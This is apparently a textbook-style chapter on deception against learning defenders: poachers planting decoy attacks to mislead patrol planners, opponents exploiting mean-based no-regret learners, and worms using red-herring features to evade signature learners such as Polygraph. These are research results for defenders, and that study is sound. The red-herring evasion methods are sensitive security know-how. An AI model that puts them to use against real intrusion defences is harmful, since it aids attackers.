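Nguyen, Sinha and He tested the idea on random games, reporting results for 40 targets. For each game they drew five patrols at random, simulated 50 honest attacks against each, and then used an algorithm to search for the rational attacker's best decoys. They averaged every result over more than 3,000 games. Deception raised the attacker's utility well above what he got by being honest, and lowered the planner's. Both effects grew quickly with his share of the attacks, which ranged from 10% to 90%. He usually pushed the estimated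 *λ* down to a very small value, and succeeded most easily when the other poachers chose almost at random.

### Counting the cost of the decoys

These simulations count only what the deceiver gains after the planner has fixed her patrol. They overstate his gain because they leave out what he loses by attacking poor targets to mislead her. Nguyen and Sinha's model counts these losses as they occur. Their planner refits her model and changes her patrol at every time step, and a single attacker, who makes up to 50 attacks per step, tries to maximise his total gain over the whole period.

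Attackers still gained from deception. The researchers generated 60 random games in which the planner could guard half the targets. With 12 targets and four time steps, an attacker who knew that the planner used quantal response averaged a payoff of 1.03 per step, compared with 0.03 without manipulation.

Much of the attacker's gain depended on knowing the planner's method. When he assumed quantal response but she used one of two more elaborate models, his average fell to 0.41 or 0.20. In one case, when he planned for the most elaborate model and she used the simplest, he did worse than an honest attacker. The planner lost heavily whether or not he knew her method.

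The attacker's average gain per step was also lower over eight steps than over four. He gives up some immediate gain to use decoys throughout, but late decoys have few remaining patrols to influence, and each makes up a smaller part of the growing record of attacks.

### A deceiver who never drops the act

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues study a lone attacker who picks a false *λ* and always attacks according to it. This resembles the complete imitation in the previous section, except that he disguises how carefully he chooses rather than what he wants. In the two-target game, a planner who knows that he is rational always guards target 1, which gives her 10 and him 1. If he always attacks at random, she guards target 2, which gives her −9.5 and him 4.5.

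In a zero-sum game, this kind of imitation gains the attacker nothing. Whatever *λ* he imitates, the planner picks the patrol that minimises his gain at that *λ*. His gain is therefore no higher than if she had used her best patrol against a rational attacker, and against that patrol he can't do better than an honest attacker, who picks the best target. The proof assumes he keeps imitating that *λ*. If he switched to his best target after she had adapted to a low *λ*, he would do at least as well as an honest attacker, and possibly better.

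An imitator may also be unsure what the planner will learn, since rangers do not find every snare. *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) models this uncertainty by letting the planner's estimate differ from the *λ* the attacker imitates by up to a margin *δ*. The attacker chooses the *λ* with the best worst-case result within that margin. Against a planner who did not suspect deception, an attacker who knew exactly what she would learn earned 61% more than an honest one. An attacker facing a *δ* of 0.25 earned 4% less than the one who knew exactly.

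His gain kept falling linearly as *δ* increased. A margin of 0.25 is small on the simulations' scale of 0 to 5, so the 4% figure probably understates the protection that incomplete records would give in a park where rangers miss most snares.

### Working back to the honest poachers

Butler and colleagues designed a defence for the case where one attacker among many is deceptive. Their planner knows that one rational attacker is manipulating her records and what share of the attacks is his. She also assumes that he expects her to be naive. So for any true *λ* of the honest poachers, she can calculate which false estimate he would have wanted her to reach.

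A higher true *λ* never leads to a lower false estimate, so the true values that could have produced the defender's estimate form a single range. She can find each end by repeated halving. A sample as small as 50 attacks may not closely match the probabilities behind it, so the researchers repeated the search with ten sets of random draws and used the smallest range that covered all the answers.

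The planner then chooses a patrol that works well against both the deceiver and the honest population. The deceiver will attack his best target. For the honest population, she assumes whichever *λ* in the range is worst for her. She weights the deceiver's part by *f* and solves the problem once for each target that might be his best.

The simulations used the same five patrols and 50 honest attacks per patrol, and each result was based on at least 200 games. As the deceiver's share of the records rose, a naive planner's utility fell steeply, while the wary planner's fell much more slowly. Against the wary planner, the deceiver did worse as his share grew. A larger share gave him more control over the estimate, but it also led her to plan mainly for a rational attacker.

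The method is slow because every step of the search requires solving the deceiver's whole problem again. The researchers stopped searches at 100 minutes. The patrol calculation alone took under ten minutes for 500 targets, but the searches reached the time limit with far fewer.

### A patrol for every estimate

In the other counter-measure, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues have the planner commit in advance to a rule that assigns a patrol to each *λ* she might learn, much like the policies in the previous section. They divide the possible values into intervals and assign one patrol to each interval, without trying to recover the truth.

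The attacker adapts to the planner's rule. Against a fixed patrol he earns more by choosing more carefully, so within any interval he imitates the highest *λ*, which leaves him one option per interval. For each option, the planner computes the patrol that is best for her among those that would make him prefer that option, and assigns every other interval the patrol that hurts him most. She then adopts the version of the rule that gives her the highest utility.

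In games with 20 to 100 targets, with each result averaged over 100 games, the rule recovered much of what a naive planner lost. The attacker had imitated a low *λ* against a naive planner, but against the rule he usually imitated one close to 10, the highest value allowed, and so behaved almost rationally.

Nguyen and Yadav proved that two patrols are enough for the planner, even when her estimate is uncertain. She needs only one if the best *λ* for her to encourage is the highest possible. Otherwise, she uses a favourable patrol if her estimate is at or below a threshold, and a punishing one if it is above. The attacker responds by imitating a *λ* far enough below the threshold that an error of *δ* cannot push the estimate above it. If there is no upper limit on the *λ* he can imitate, this rule gives the planner at least as much as she would get from a truthful rational attacker.

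The rule can give the planner more, as the paper's example with one guard and three targets shows. The rule places the guard permanently at target 2 if the planner's estimate is at most 0.25, and otherwise imposes a patrol that holds the attacker to 0.33 or less. The attacker therefore prefers to attack at random, which earns him 1. A third of his attacks run into the guard, so the planner averages 0.67, compared with 0.44 in the standard equilibrium against a truthful rational attacker.

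That result holds only if he keeps attacking at random. Target 3 is unguarded under the favourable patrol and worth 3 to him. If he attacked at random until the planner estimated his *λ* as 0, and then attacked only target 3, he would triple his earnings. She would get 0, less than if she had never used the rule.

### If the planner is wrong about the deceiver

The deceivers in these studies are all programs that compute their best decoys for randomly generated payoffs, usually with full knowledge of how the planner learns. The simulations show that a planner who trusts her records could lose a great deal to such an opponent, but they cannot show how often real attackers try this or how well they would do it. Patrol records alone would not show this either, because a decoy raid on a poor target looks the same as a raid by a careless poacher.

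Butler and colleagues also test the counter-measures under favourable conditions. They give the planner the deceiver's true share of the attacks, and the deceiver reasons exactly as the planner assumes. A deceiver who expected the planner's correction could plan around it, and the planner would then compute the wrong range. They defend their assumption with evidence that people rarely reason more than a few steps ahead about each other. But their deceiver solves a difficult optimisation problem perfectly, and someone able to do that might well think one step further.

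A defender's model of the attacker can still be useful if its errors are accidental. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, simulated defenders who set honeypots. Across 144 scenarios with errors in the defender's assumptions, defenders who planned for a quantal-response attacker earned between 46% and 175% more than those who planned for a perfectly rational one. Deliberate deception is harder to handle because the attacker chooses the error that helps him most.

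A planner who doubts both her records and her model of the deceiver can still use her maximin strategy. In the two-target game, she guards target 1 about 16% of the time, which gives her −15.2 per attack wherever the attackers strike. That is better than the −20 she gets after learning from the decoys, but far worse than the −2.6 she would average with honest records.

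## A defender that follows a no-regret rule

The planners in the last two sections learned by fitting a model of the attacker, and he misled them by acting like a different attacker whom the model could also describe. A defender can learn without such a model by keeping a running score of how well each of her options would have done and shifting towards the better ones. Some rules of this kind have a guarantee called no regret, which holds whatever the opponent does. But an opponent who knows that a learner follows a common no-regret rule can sometimes choose his early moves so that her later moves benefit him.

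### What regret measures

Suppose a guard watches one of three gates each day and scores 1 if an intruder tries that gate. She always picks the gate that intruders have tried most often so far. If two gates are tied, she picks the one they tried more recently.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate the intruder tries | A | A | B | B | C | C | |
| Gate the guard watches | A | A | A | A | B | B | |
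| Guard's score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score for always watching A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score for always watching B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score for always watching C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Her regret is the score she would have had by staying at the best single gate in hindsight, minus her own score. Staying at any one gate would have scored 2, and she also scored 2, so her regret is 0. If she had been at B on day 2, she would have scored 1 and her regret would be 1.

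A rule is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every sequence of moves by the opponent. For example, regret equal to the square root of the number of rounds would be 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the average would keep shrinking.

In the long run, a no-regret learner averages at least her maximin value, because some fixed option would have earned her that much or more against whatever mix of moves the opponent used.

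In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) point out that regret has a weakness as a measure when the opponent adapts to the learner. It compares her score with what a fixed option would have earned against the same moves, but the opponent would have made different moves if she had played that option.

Swap regret is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. For each option the learner used, we calculate how much more the best alternative would have earned in the rounds when she used it, then add up these amounts. The guard watched A on the first four days and scored 2, and no other gate would have scored more. She watched B on the last two days and scored 0, when C would have scored 2. Her swap regret is therefore 2, even though her ordinary regret is 0. A no-swap-regret rule keeps swap regret growing more slowly than the number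 of rounds.

### Multiplicative weights, step by step

The guard's rule is easy to predict and can do badly against an intruder who predicts it. Multiplicative weights, one of the standard no-regret rules, softens it by adding randomness:

1. Give every option a running total of 0.
2. Choose an option at random, with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *ηY*, where *Y* is the option's running total and *η* is a fixed learning rate.
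3. See what the opponent did, and work out what each option would have earned against it.
4. Add those amounts to the running totals and return to step 2.

This is the quantal-response formula from the previous section, with running totals in place of expected gains. The name comes from step 4, because adding 1 to an option's total multiplies its weight by *e* to the power *η*.

With a learning rate of 1, a guard using this rule starts by watching each gate with probability 1/3. After two days the totals are 2, 0 and 0, so the weights are about 7.4, 1 and 1, and she watches A with probability 79%. After four days A and B both have a total of 2, and she watches each with probability 47%. She watches C with probability 6%, and the intruder goes there next.

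In long games the learning rate is usually small, so no single round changes the defender's behaviour much. Step 3 assumes she knows what her other options would have earned. If she sees only the result of the option she chose, she can use a variant called Exp3, which estimates the missing results and occasionally tries options at random to keep the estimates usable.

### Rules that favour the best record

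Multiplicative weights belongs to a broad family of mean-based rules, which nearly always play whatever has done best on average so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines these rules using a small tolerance, *τ*. In a game of *T* rounds, whenever one option's total payoff so far trails another's by more than *τT*, the rule must play the trailing option with probability at most *τ*. The tolerance must shrink towards 0 as games get longer.

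This is easy to check for multiplicative weights. In a game of 10,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01, an option that trails by 500 has at most *e*⁻⁵ times the leader's weight. The rule therefore plays it with probability below 0.7%, well within a tolerance of 5%.

Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, list several other widely used mean-based rules, including Exp3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and plays the highest. But a mean-based rule is not always no-regret. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, construct a mean-based learner whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In their example, two options alternate in paying off, so their totals stay nearly equal, and the definition of mean-based allows the learner to pick the wrong one every time. They also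 prove that a version of Exp3 is both mean-based and no-regret.

Braverman and colleagues introduced mean-based rules in 2018 to show how a seller could exploit a buyer who used one. As Durmann and Kleber describe it, the seller starts with low prices, which make high bids look rewarding, and then raises the prices. The buyer keeps bidding high because the early profits still dominate the record of past results.

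### How early moves set up a later gain

Deng and colleagues asked what an opponent can achieve against a no-regret learner in any game with a finite number of moves. Their benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg value, the payoff he could expect in a single round as the leader. In the patrol games, the defender was the leader.

The attacker can get at least that much per round, or as close to it as he likes, under the mild condition that none of the defender's options is redundant. He plays his Stackelberg mix, adjusted slightly so that the response he wants is strictly best for the defender. Any other response then lowers her payoff by a fixed amount in that round, so a no-regret learner can choose it in only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

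Deng and colleagues constructed the following game to show that the opponent can sometimes get more. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.1 stands for the square root of the tolerance *τ*, here 0.01, and it shrinks towards 0 in longer games.

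The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. He gains only when he plays Bottom and she plays Right. If he commits to Bottom more than half the time, her best response is Mid, and he loses 2. At exactly half, Mid and Right are equally good for her. If she picks Right, he wins 2 in half the rounds and loses 2 in the other half, so he averages 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and he plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the last 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner starts with Left and then always plays the option with the highest running total.

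| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Option in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | −250 | 0 | Left |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left and Right level |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Mid and Right level |

During the first half, Left earns her a little every round and Mid falls far behind. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left starts losing 1 per round, and its lead is gone within 50 rounds. Mid is now the best reply, since it would earn her 1 per round, but it begins the second half 500 points down, so she moves to Right and stays there. The opponent collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900.

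The attacker therefore averages 0.9 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every mean-based learner, and that the attacker's average approaches 1 as the game gets longer. He does not need to watch the defender's moves or know which mean-based rule she uses.

Both of his plans use Top half the time, so the extra gain comes from the order. When he mixes the two moves, she plays Right throughout and he loses 2 on every Top. He loses nothing on the Tops if he plays them all first, because she plays Left during those rounds. The Tops are decoys, meant to give Mid a bad record. Their effect lasts only until round 1,000, when Mid catches up. If he kept playing Bottom after that, she would switch to Mid and he would lose 2 per round.

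### When the order of moves gains nothing

The trick works only if the learner has at least three options. Deng and colleagues prove that against a no-regret learner with only two, no opponent can average more than his Stackelberg value, apart from an amount that vanishes in long games. With two options there are only three swaps: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange them. A no-regret rule rules out a lasting gain from either of the first two swaps, and the gain from an exchange is the sum of those two gains, so the learner has no swap regret either.

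A no-swap-regret rule holds the opponent to the same limit however many options the learner has. In the rounds where she plays Right, the opponent uses some mix of moves. Because she has no swap regret, Right must be close to her best response to that mix. The opponent therefore does no better in those rounds than a leader who had committed to the mix, and no leader can get more than the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to each of her other options.

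In the 1,000-round game, the learner's swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned her 1 in each of the 450 rounds she played Right. If she followed a no-swap-regret rule, she could not keep making this mistake for so large a share of the game. A known method converts any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule.

Rubinstein and Zhao report that Mansour and colleagues showed in 2022 that this stronger guarantee is also necessary. If a rule has lasting swap regret in one game, there is some game, not necessarily the same one, in which an opponent can beat his Stackelberg value against it. Rubinstein and Zhao studied an auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays what he bid. When the learner's value for the item is fixed and public, a bidder who knows that she uses a mean-based no-regret rule cannot beat his Stackelberg value, but he can sometimes do much better when her value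 is private and changes from round to round.

An ordinary no-regret rule is also enough to keep the opponent from averaging more than his Stackelberg value if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The rule guarantees the learner a minimum average payoff, and the opponent can get at most the rest.

### From general games to defence

These theorems concern general games, and Deng and colleagues do not present their learner as a defender. Their results suit a defender who repeatedly chooses among a few fixed responses and can score each of them afterwards. They are less suited to the patrol games, where the attacker sees the coverage before he strikes, because both sides move at the same time in Deng and colleagues' model.

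A no-regret rule is safe if every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender, because the constant-sum result then applies. Many security problems are not constant-sum. A poacher may value an animal at its black-market price while the agency values the survival of the herd, and a spammer's profit is usually smaller than the harm the spam causes. In such problems, a defender with three or more options has a reason to prefer a no-swap-regret rule, although the theorems do not show that any particular real defence resembles the example.

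The opponent in the example also knows the learner's payoffs. Without that knowledge, he may struggle to find his Stackelberg strategy. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds he needs can grow exponentially with the number of moves he has. It then shows that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number for a large set of games. Keeping a defender's payoffs secret can therefore slow an attacker down, but much of the benefit disappears if he can build a good simulator of the defender.

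### How hard it is to find the best plan

The two-halves plan beats the Stackelberg value, but it may not be the best plan in every game. Deng and colleagues treated the search for the best plan as a problem of steering the learner. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on her running totals, so those totals describe her state, and each of the opponent's moves changes them in a known way. He wants a sequence of moves that keeps her for as long as possible in states where her choices suit him. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute that sequence.

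Assos and colleagues proved in 2025 that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in *T* can always find a plan close to the best one against multiplicative weights. P ≠ NP is the standard assumption that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In some games, any such algorithm must fall short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts.

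The proof uses games in which a good plan against the learner would give a short route through a set of cities. Finding such a route is a version of the travelling salesman problem that is hard even to approximate. The proof covers learners who change very slowly. It also lets the number of options grow with the length of the game, though the growth can be slow.

P ≠ NP remains an unproved assumption, but a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, no longer stands. It held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. The running time that Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports for OpenAI's algorithm still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result of Assos and colleagues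 is unaffected. They had suggested that the exponential time hypothesis might extend their result to smaller games, but it can no longer be used for that.

The result gives a defender little reassurance, because it concerns the best possible plan in worst-case games. The plan in the example is profitable and takes no computation. Assos and colleagues also list cases in which researchers have found efficient methods, including games where each side has two moves, learners with a short memory, and several kinds of auction and contract.

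### Exploited without regret

Durmann and Kleber found that the learner in the example can have no regret even though her opponent does so well. In the 1,000-round version, she earns 50 from Left in the first half, loses 50 on it before she abandons it, and earns nothing on Right, for a total of 0. Mid and Right would each have earned 0 over the whole game, so her regret is also 0.

Durmann and Kleber conclude that mean-based learners are more "predictable" than other no-regret learners, but not necessarily exploitable. They compare choosing such a rule to committing first in a Stackelberg game, which may not be a disadvantage. They also cite work on pricing and other repeated games in which the learner and her opponent both gain.

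The learner in this game loses nothing by the usual comparison. She gets 0, as she would if the opponent played his Stackelberg mix, so his extra 900 does not come out of her payoff. If a defender's payoffs already include all the damage she cares about, the attacker's profit alone should not worry her.

But zero regret does not show that she played well. She played Right for 450 rounds when Mid would have earned her 450 in total. Ordinary regret does not capture this because it compares her earnings only with what she would have earned by playing one option throughout. Durmann and Kleber acknowledge that mean-based rules seem incompatible with stronger measures of regret. A defender choosing a learning rule should therefore consider swap regret, which is one such measure, especially if her opponent's behaviour may change partway through.

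### Reacting slowly on purpose

As the patrol games showed, a planner can discourage an impatient attacker from misleading her by waiting before she acts on what she observes. Haghtalab and colleagues also work out how long she has to wait. If the attacker values each round at a fraction *γ* of the one before, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, he will give up no more than *ε* in any round to mislead her when the delay is at least

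*D* = *H* × ln(*H*/*ε*), where *H* = 1/(1 − *γ*)

*H* is roughly the number of rounds the attacker looks ahead. Limiting the attacker's sacrifice to 0.05 requires a delay of 53 rounds if *H* is 10 and 761 rounds, more than fourteen times as long, if *H* is 100.

Because of the delay, the planner uses poor patrols for longer. Haghtalab and colleagues measure the resulting loss with a different kind of regret, which compares her results with those of her best commitment against an attacker who always responds honestly. Unlike ordinary regret, this comparison takes the attacker's responses into account.

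The simplest way to add a delay is to run *D* copies of the learning method in turn, so that each copy sees the result of its last action before it acts again. This can multiply the defender's regret by *D*. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues found a method that adds less regret. The defender tries one experimental patrol, then uses her best current estimate for the rest of the delay before she acts on the result. The early delays add a lot of regret because her estimate is poor, but the later ones add very little.

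With *n* targets and *T* rounds, her total regret then grows roughly as

*n* × (log *T* + *H*)

if one ignores constants and smaller factors. The first term is the cost of learning and the second is the price of the delay. On this rough scale, with 50 targets, the second term is 500 for an attacker who looks 10 rounds ahead and 5,000 for one who looks 100 rounds ahead. The price does not keep growing with the length of the game, so a planner who expects to patrol for many years can afford it more easily than one who needs good patrols this season.

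When the attacker strikes a target, the learning method estimates that the target needs at least its current coverage, minus a small margin in case the attacker's choice was slightly dishonest. By repeating this, the method approaches the best coverages from below.

If the planner does not know how far ahead the attacker looks, she can run several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The searches with long enough delays give reliable answers, which she uses to narrow down the others. Her regret then grows roughly as *n* × log *T* × (log *T* + *H*), so not knowing how far ahead he looks multiplies the part of her regret that comes from the delay by about log *T*.

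Waiting before using each observation would not have helped the learner in Deng and colleagues' example, because her opponent does not discount the future and will spend half the game preparing for the other half. She adapted too slowly because she let 500 old rounds outweigh the current ones. A mean-based learner responds to each new observation immediately, but only slightly, and never forgets the old ones, whereas a planner who delays using observations can still discard old evidence when she acts.

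### Relative speed decides who leads

Delay also affects which side has to anticipate the other. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study a decision-maker who classifies people or messages while the people being classified adapt to her rule. Zrnic and colleagues show that which side leads depends on how often each side updates, whereas earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads.

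They use a spam filter to explain why. If a filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past it as it is. The filter's operator leads, because she can choose a filter that will still work after the spammers adapt. If she retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their messages only once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them. Their results for the week depend on the filter produced by retraining on their new messages, so the spammers now lead and choose messages with the retraining in mind.

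The same reasoning applies whenever one side moves much faster than the other. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's moves. The slower side learns to expect this and chooses accordingly, as a Stackelberg leader would. Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads, if the difference in speed is large enough and some technical conditions hold.

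Research on ride-sharing by Möhlmann and Zalmanson provides a real example. Drivers sometimes arranged to log off together, which made the pricing algorithm detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on to collect the higher fares. Logging off earned them nothing in itself, but it worked as a decoy because the algorithm reacted faster than the drivers changed their plans.

Fast retraining therefore gives the other side the lead, but this can benefit both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' models, a decision-maker uses linear regression to predict people's outcomes, and those people alter their features to raise their predicted scores. Suppose they can shift their features by up to 2 units, and the true relationship between features and outcomes has strength 1.

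| Who leads | Size of the shift | Decision-maker's error beyond unavoidable noise | Average rise in predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The people she classifies | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the people lead, they know that a retrained model will give less weight to features they have shifted heavily, so they shift them less. This leaves the data more informative, and both sides do better. If the people can shift by at most 1 unit, it makes no difference who leads. In simulations with logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two classes, Zrnic and colleagues also found that both sides did better when the people led, provided the people could manipulate their features enough and high-scoring cases were not too common.

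Zrnic and colleagues prove these mutual benefits only for linear and logistic regression, with people who only want higher scores. An attacker who gains from the defender's errors may have no reason to hold back.

The theory also assumes that the other side updates at a fixed pace that the decision-maker can measure. Real attackers can change their pace. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and they may end up not interacting at all.

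## Worm signatures learned from misleading samples

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in software that accepts messages from the network. Defenders block worms with signatures, patterns of bytes that appear in the worm's messages and rarely in other traffic. In the early 2000s, experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared. Researchers then built programs to learn them faster. The same message can infect a machine and mislead one of these programs, so the attacker doesn't have to give up an attack to mislead the defender, whereas a poacher who raids a poor area to mislead a planner gives up a better raid.

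### How Polygraph learned a signature

The first such programs looked for one long string of bytes that every copy of a worm shared. A polymorphic worm defeats them by changing its content at every infection attempt, for example by encrypting its code with a new key. Newsome, Karp and Song (2005), in *Polygraph*, argued that part of such a worm's message must still stay the same, because the worm has to trigger a particular flaw and the flaw requires certain content. In an attack on a web server, the fixed part might include the standard words of a web request, which lead the server to the faulty code, and a value that makes the server jump to the attacker's code. The researchers examined more than fifteen known flaws, and nearly all required some fixed content.

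Their system, Polygraph, searched for this necessary content. A flow classifier first sorted traffic into a suspicious pool of likely worm samples and an innocuous pool of ordinary messages. The classifier might flag traffic from any machine that was scanning the network for victims, or it might monitor a server to see which messages took it over. These methods are too inaccurate or too slow to filter all traffic, but Polygraph used them only to collect examples.

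Polygraph then extracted tokens, short strings that many suspicious samples share, and built three types of signature from them. A conjunction signature matches a message that contains every token common to all the samples. A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order. A Bayes signature scores each token by how much more common it is in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous one, and flags a message whose total score passes a threshold.

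The researchers tested the system on a polymorphic version of a real attack on the Apache web server. Three samples were enough to produce signatures that caught every new copy of the worm. The researchers measured false positives on 125,301 web requests.

| Signature | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Longest string shared by all samples | 92.5% |
| Best single string | 0.008% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% |
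| Token subsequence | 0.0008% |
| Bayes | 0.008% |

The longest shared string was a standard part of web requests, so it was useless on its own. Requiring all the tokens in order cut the false positives to a single request.

Some worms may have too little necessary content for this to work. In *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues (2007) showed that Polygraph and its successor Hamsa rely on an assumption that some flaws don't satisfy.

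### Red herrings

A conjunction signature contains everything the samples have in common, whether or not the worm needs it to work. *Polygraph* warned that a worm could include some fixed tokens for a while and then stop. A year later, *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how much damage this could do.

They assumed that the flow classifier made no mistakes, so every sample in the suspicious pool was a worm. The attacker plants irrelevant features, called red herrings, in parts of the message that can vary without breaking the exploit. The learner includes these features in the signature, and later copies of the worm evade the signature by leaving them out.

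In the dropped version of the attack, every early copy of the worm contains all the planted features. Suppose these are A, B and C, and the worm's necessary content is N. The learner produces a signature that requires N, A, B and C. The worm then stops including A, and the signature misses every new copy. Once the learner has caught a copy without A, it shortens the signature to N, B and C, and the worm stops including B. The learner reaches the correct signature only when the worm has no planted features left to drop. If there are 400 planted features and the learner gets one new sample per update, the signature misses every copy until the learner has 400 samples, and catches every copy after that.

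The attacker has to find out when a new signature comes into use, although reacting late costs him little. The randomised version avoids the problem. Each copy includes each planted feature with probability *p*, independently of the others. By chance, some features will appear in all the samples the learner has seen, and the signature will require them. With *α* planted features and *s* samples, the expected number in the signature is

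*k* = *α* × *p*ˢ

A new copy matches the signature only if it happens to contain all *k* of these features, which has a probability of about *p*ᵏ. The expected false negative rate is therefore

*F* = 1 − *p*ᵏ

With 400 planted features, *p* = 0.995 and 100 samples, each feature has a 61% chance of appearing in all 100 samples, so the signature requires about 242 of them. A new copy contains all 242 only 30% of the time, so the filter misses 70% of new copies. When the researchers generated worm samples of this kind and ran Polygraph's conjunction learner on them, the measured rates agreed with the formula.

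These calculations assume that the learner keeps every sample it collects. Discarding old samples would make it do worse, because an attacker could then prevent it from ever settling on a correct signature, as Newsome and colleagues note. The mean-based learner in the previous section, by contrast, did badly because it never discarded old rounds. Sorting the samples into groups and learning a signature for each does not help either, because a smaller group has more features in common by chance, so its signature is stricter and misses more copies of the worm.

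A learner can partly resist red herring attacks by requiring fewer tokens in its signatures. *Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) presents a system of the same name as fast and resilient to attack. The system stops adding tokens once its signature flags few enough innocuous messages. Under the attack in the worked example, it missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. *Hamsa* also proves bounds on the system's false negatives. As Newsome and colleagues point out, these bounds apply to samples already in the suspicious pool, whereas a red herring attack causes the learner to miss copies that arrive later.

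### What the delay costs

To see how far a worm could spread in the meantime, Newsome and colleagues simulated an outbreak with one million vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. The learner monitored 1,000 addresses and received a sample whenever the worm tried one of them. The worm chose addresses at random, so at first it infected about 1,000 machines for every sample the learner received.

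| Worm | Machines infected | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic, with no planted features | 4,990 | 0.5% |
| Randomised red herrings, *p* = 0.999 | 305,000 | 30.5% |
| Dropped red herrings | 330,000 | 33.0% |

The researchers assumed that the learner needed five samples to stop the ordinary polymorphic worm, which gives the figure of nearly 5,000 infections. The dropped version used 400 planted features, so the learner needed 400 samples to stop it. It infected somewhat fewer than 400,000 machines because, as it spread, it increasingly hit machines it had already infected.

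The randomised worm, which also had 400 planted features, did almost as much damage in a different way. By the formula above, the signature missed only about a third of copies at first. But it improved so slowly that it still missed 14% after 1,000 samples.

The model favours the defender by assuming that the learner recognises every sample correctly, updates its signature instantly and protects every vulnerable machine at the same moment. In practice, it would be difficult to send even one signature to every machine before a fast worm reached them all. Delays would make the version in which the attacker drops features much worse for the defender, because the worm could spread freely during each of 400 updates. Random scanning also gives the learner more samples than a better coordinated worm would. Other assumptions favour the attacker, since the model leaves out patching and cleaning and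 has the attacker drop each feature as soon as the signature changes.

The result also depends heavily on how many addresses the learner monitors. By the same formula, monitoring 10,000 addresses would reduce the damage from the dropped version to about 39,000 machines, because the learner would collect its 400 samples much sooner. The worm's speed doesn't matter in this model, because a worm that scans twice as fast also delivers samples twice as fast.

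Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*, worked out how quickly a defender must learn to contain a worm that does not try to mislead it. In their model, the probability of missing a copy after *l* samples is

(*A* / (*A* + *l*))ᵃ

where a larger *A* delays learning and a larger *a* speeds it up. They prove that the defender needs *a* to be greater than 1 to contain the outbreak. With 350,000 vulnerable machines, *A* = 1,000 and a classifier that samples one malicious message in a thousand, the worm infects at most 83 machines when *a* is 2. When *a* is 1 or less, the number of infections has no such ceiling.

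The model leaves out deceptive worms because, as of 2019, nobody had seen such an attack outside research. Worm authors usually didn't change a worm's method after releasing it. The figure of 330,000 therefore measures the risk of using a conjunction learner, and there is no record of a real outbreak to compare it with.

### A threshold that red herrings cannot move

Polygraph's Bayes learner resisted both versions of the attack because it set its threshold to keep false positives in the innocuous pool below a chosen rate. Suppose nearly all innocuous messages score 4 points or less, so the learner flags anything above 4, and a worm's necessary content scores 6. If the worm plants features worth another 10 points, its copies score 16, but the threshold stays at 4 because the planted features do not appear in innocuous messages. When the worm drops those features, its score falls back to 6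 and the filter still catches it.

Setting the threshold as high as possible while still catching every sample in the suspicious pool would reduce false positives, but it would also make the worm's escape easier. The threshold would be just under 16, and the worm could get below it by dropping a single feature. A threshold based on other people's messages is much harder for the attacker to move, because red herrings change the scores of his own messages.

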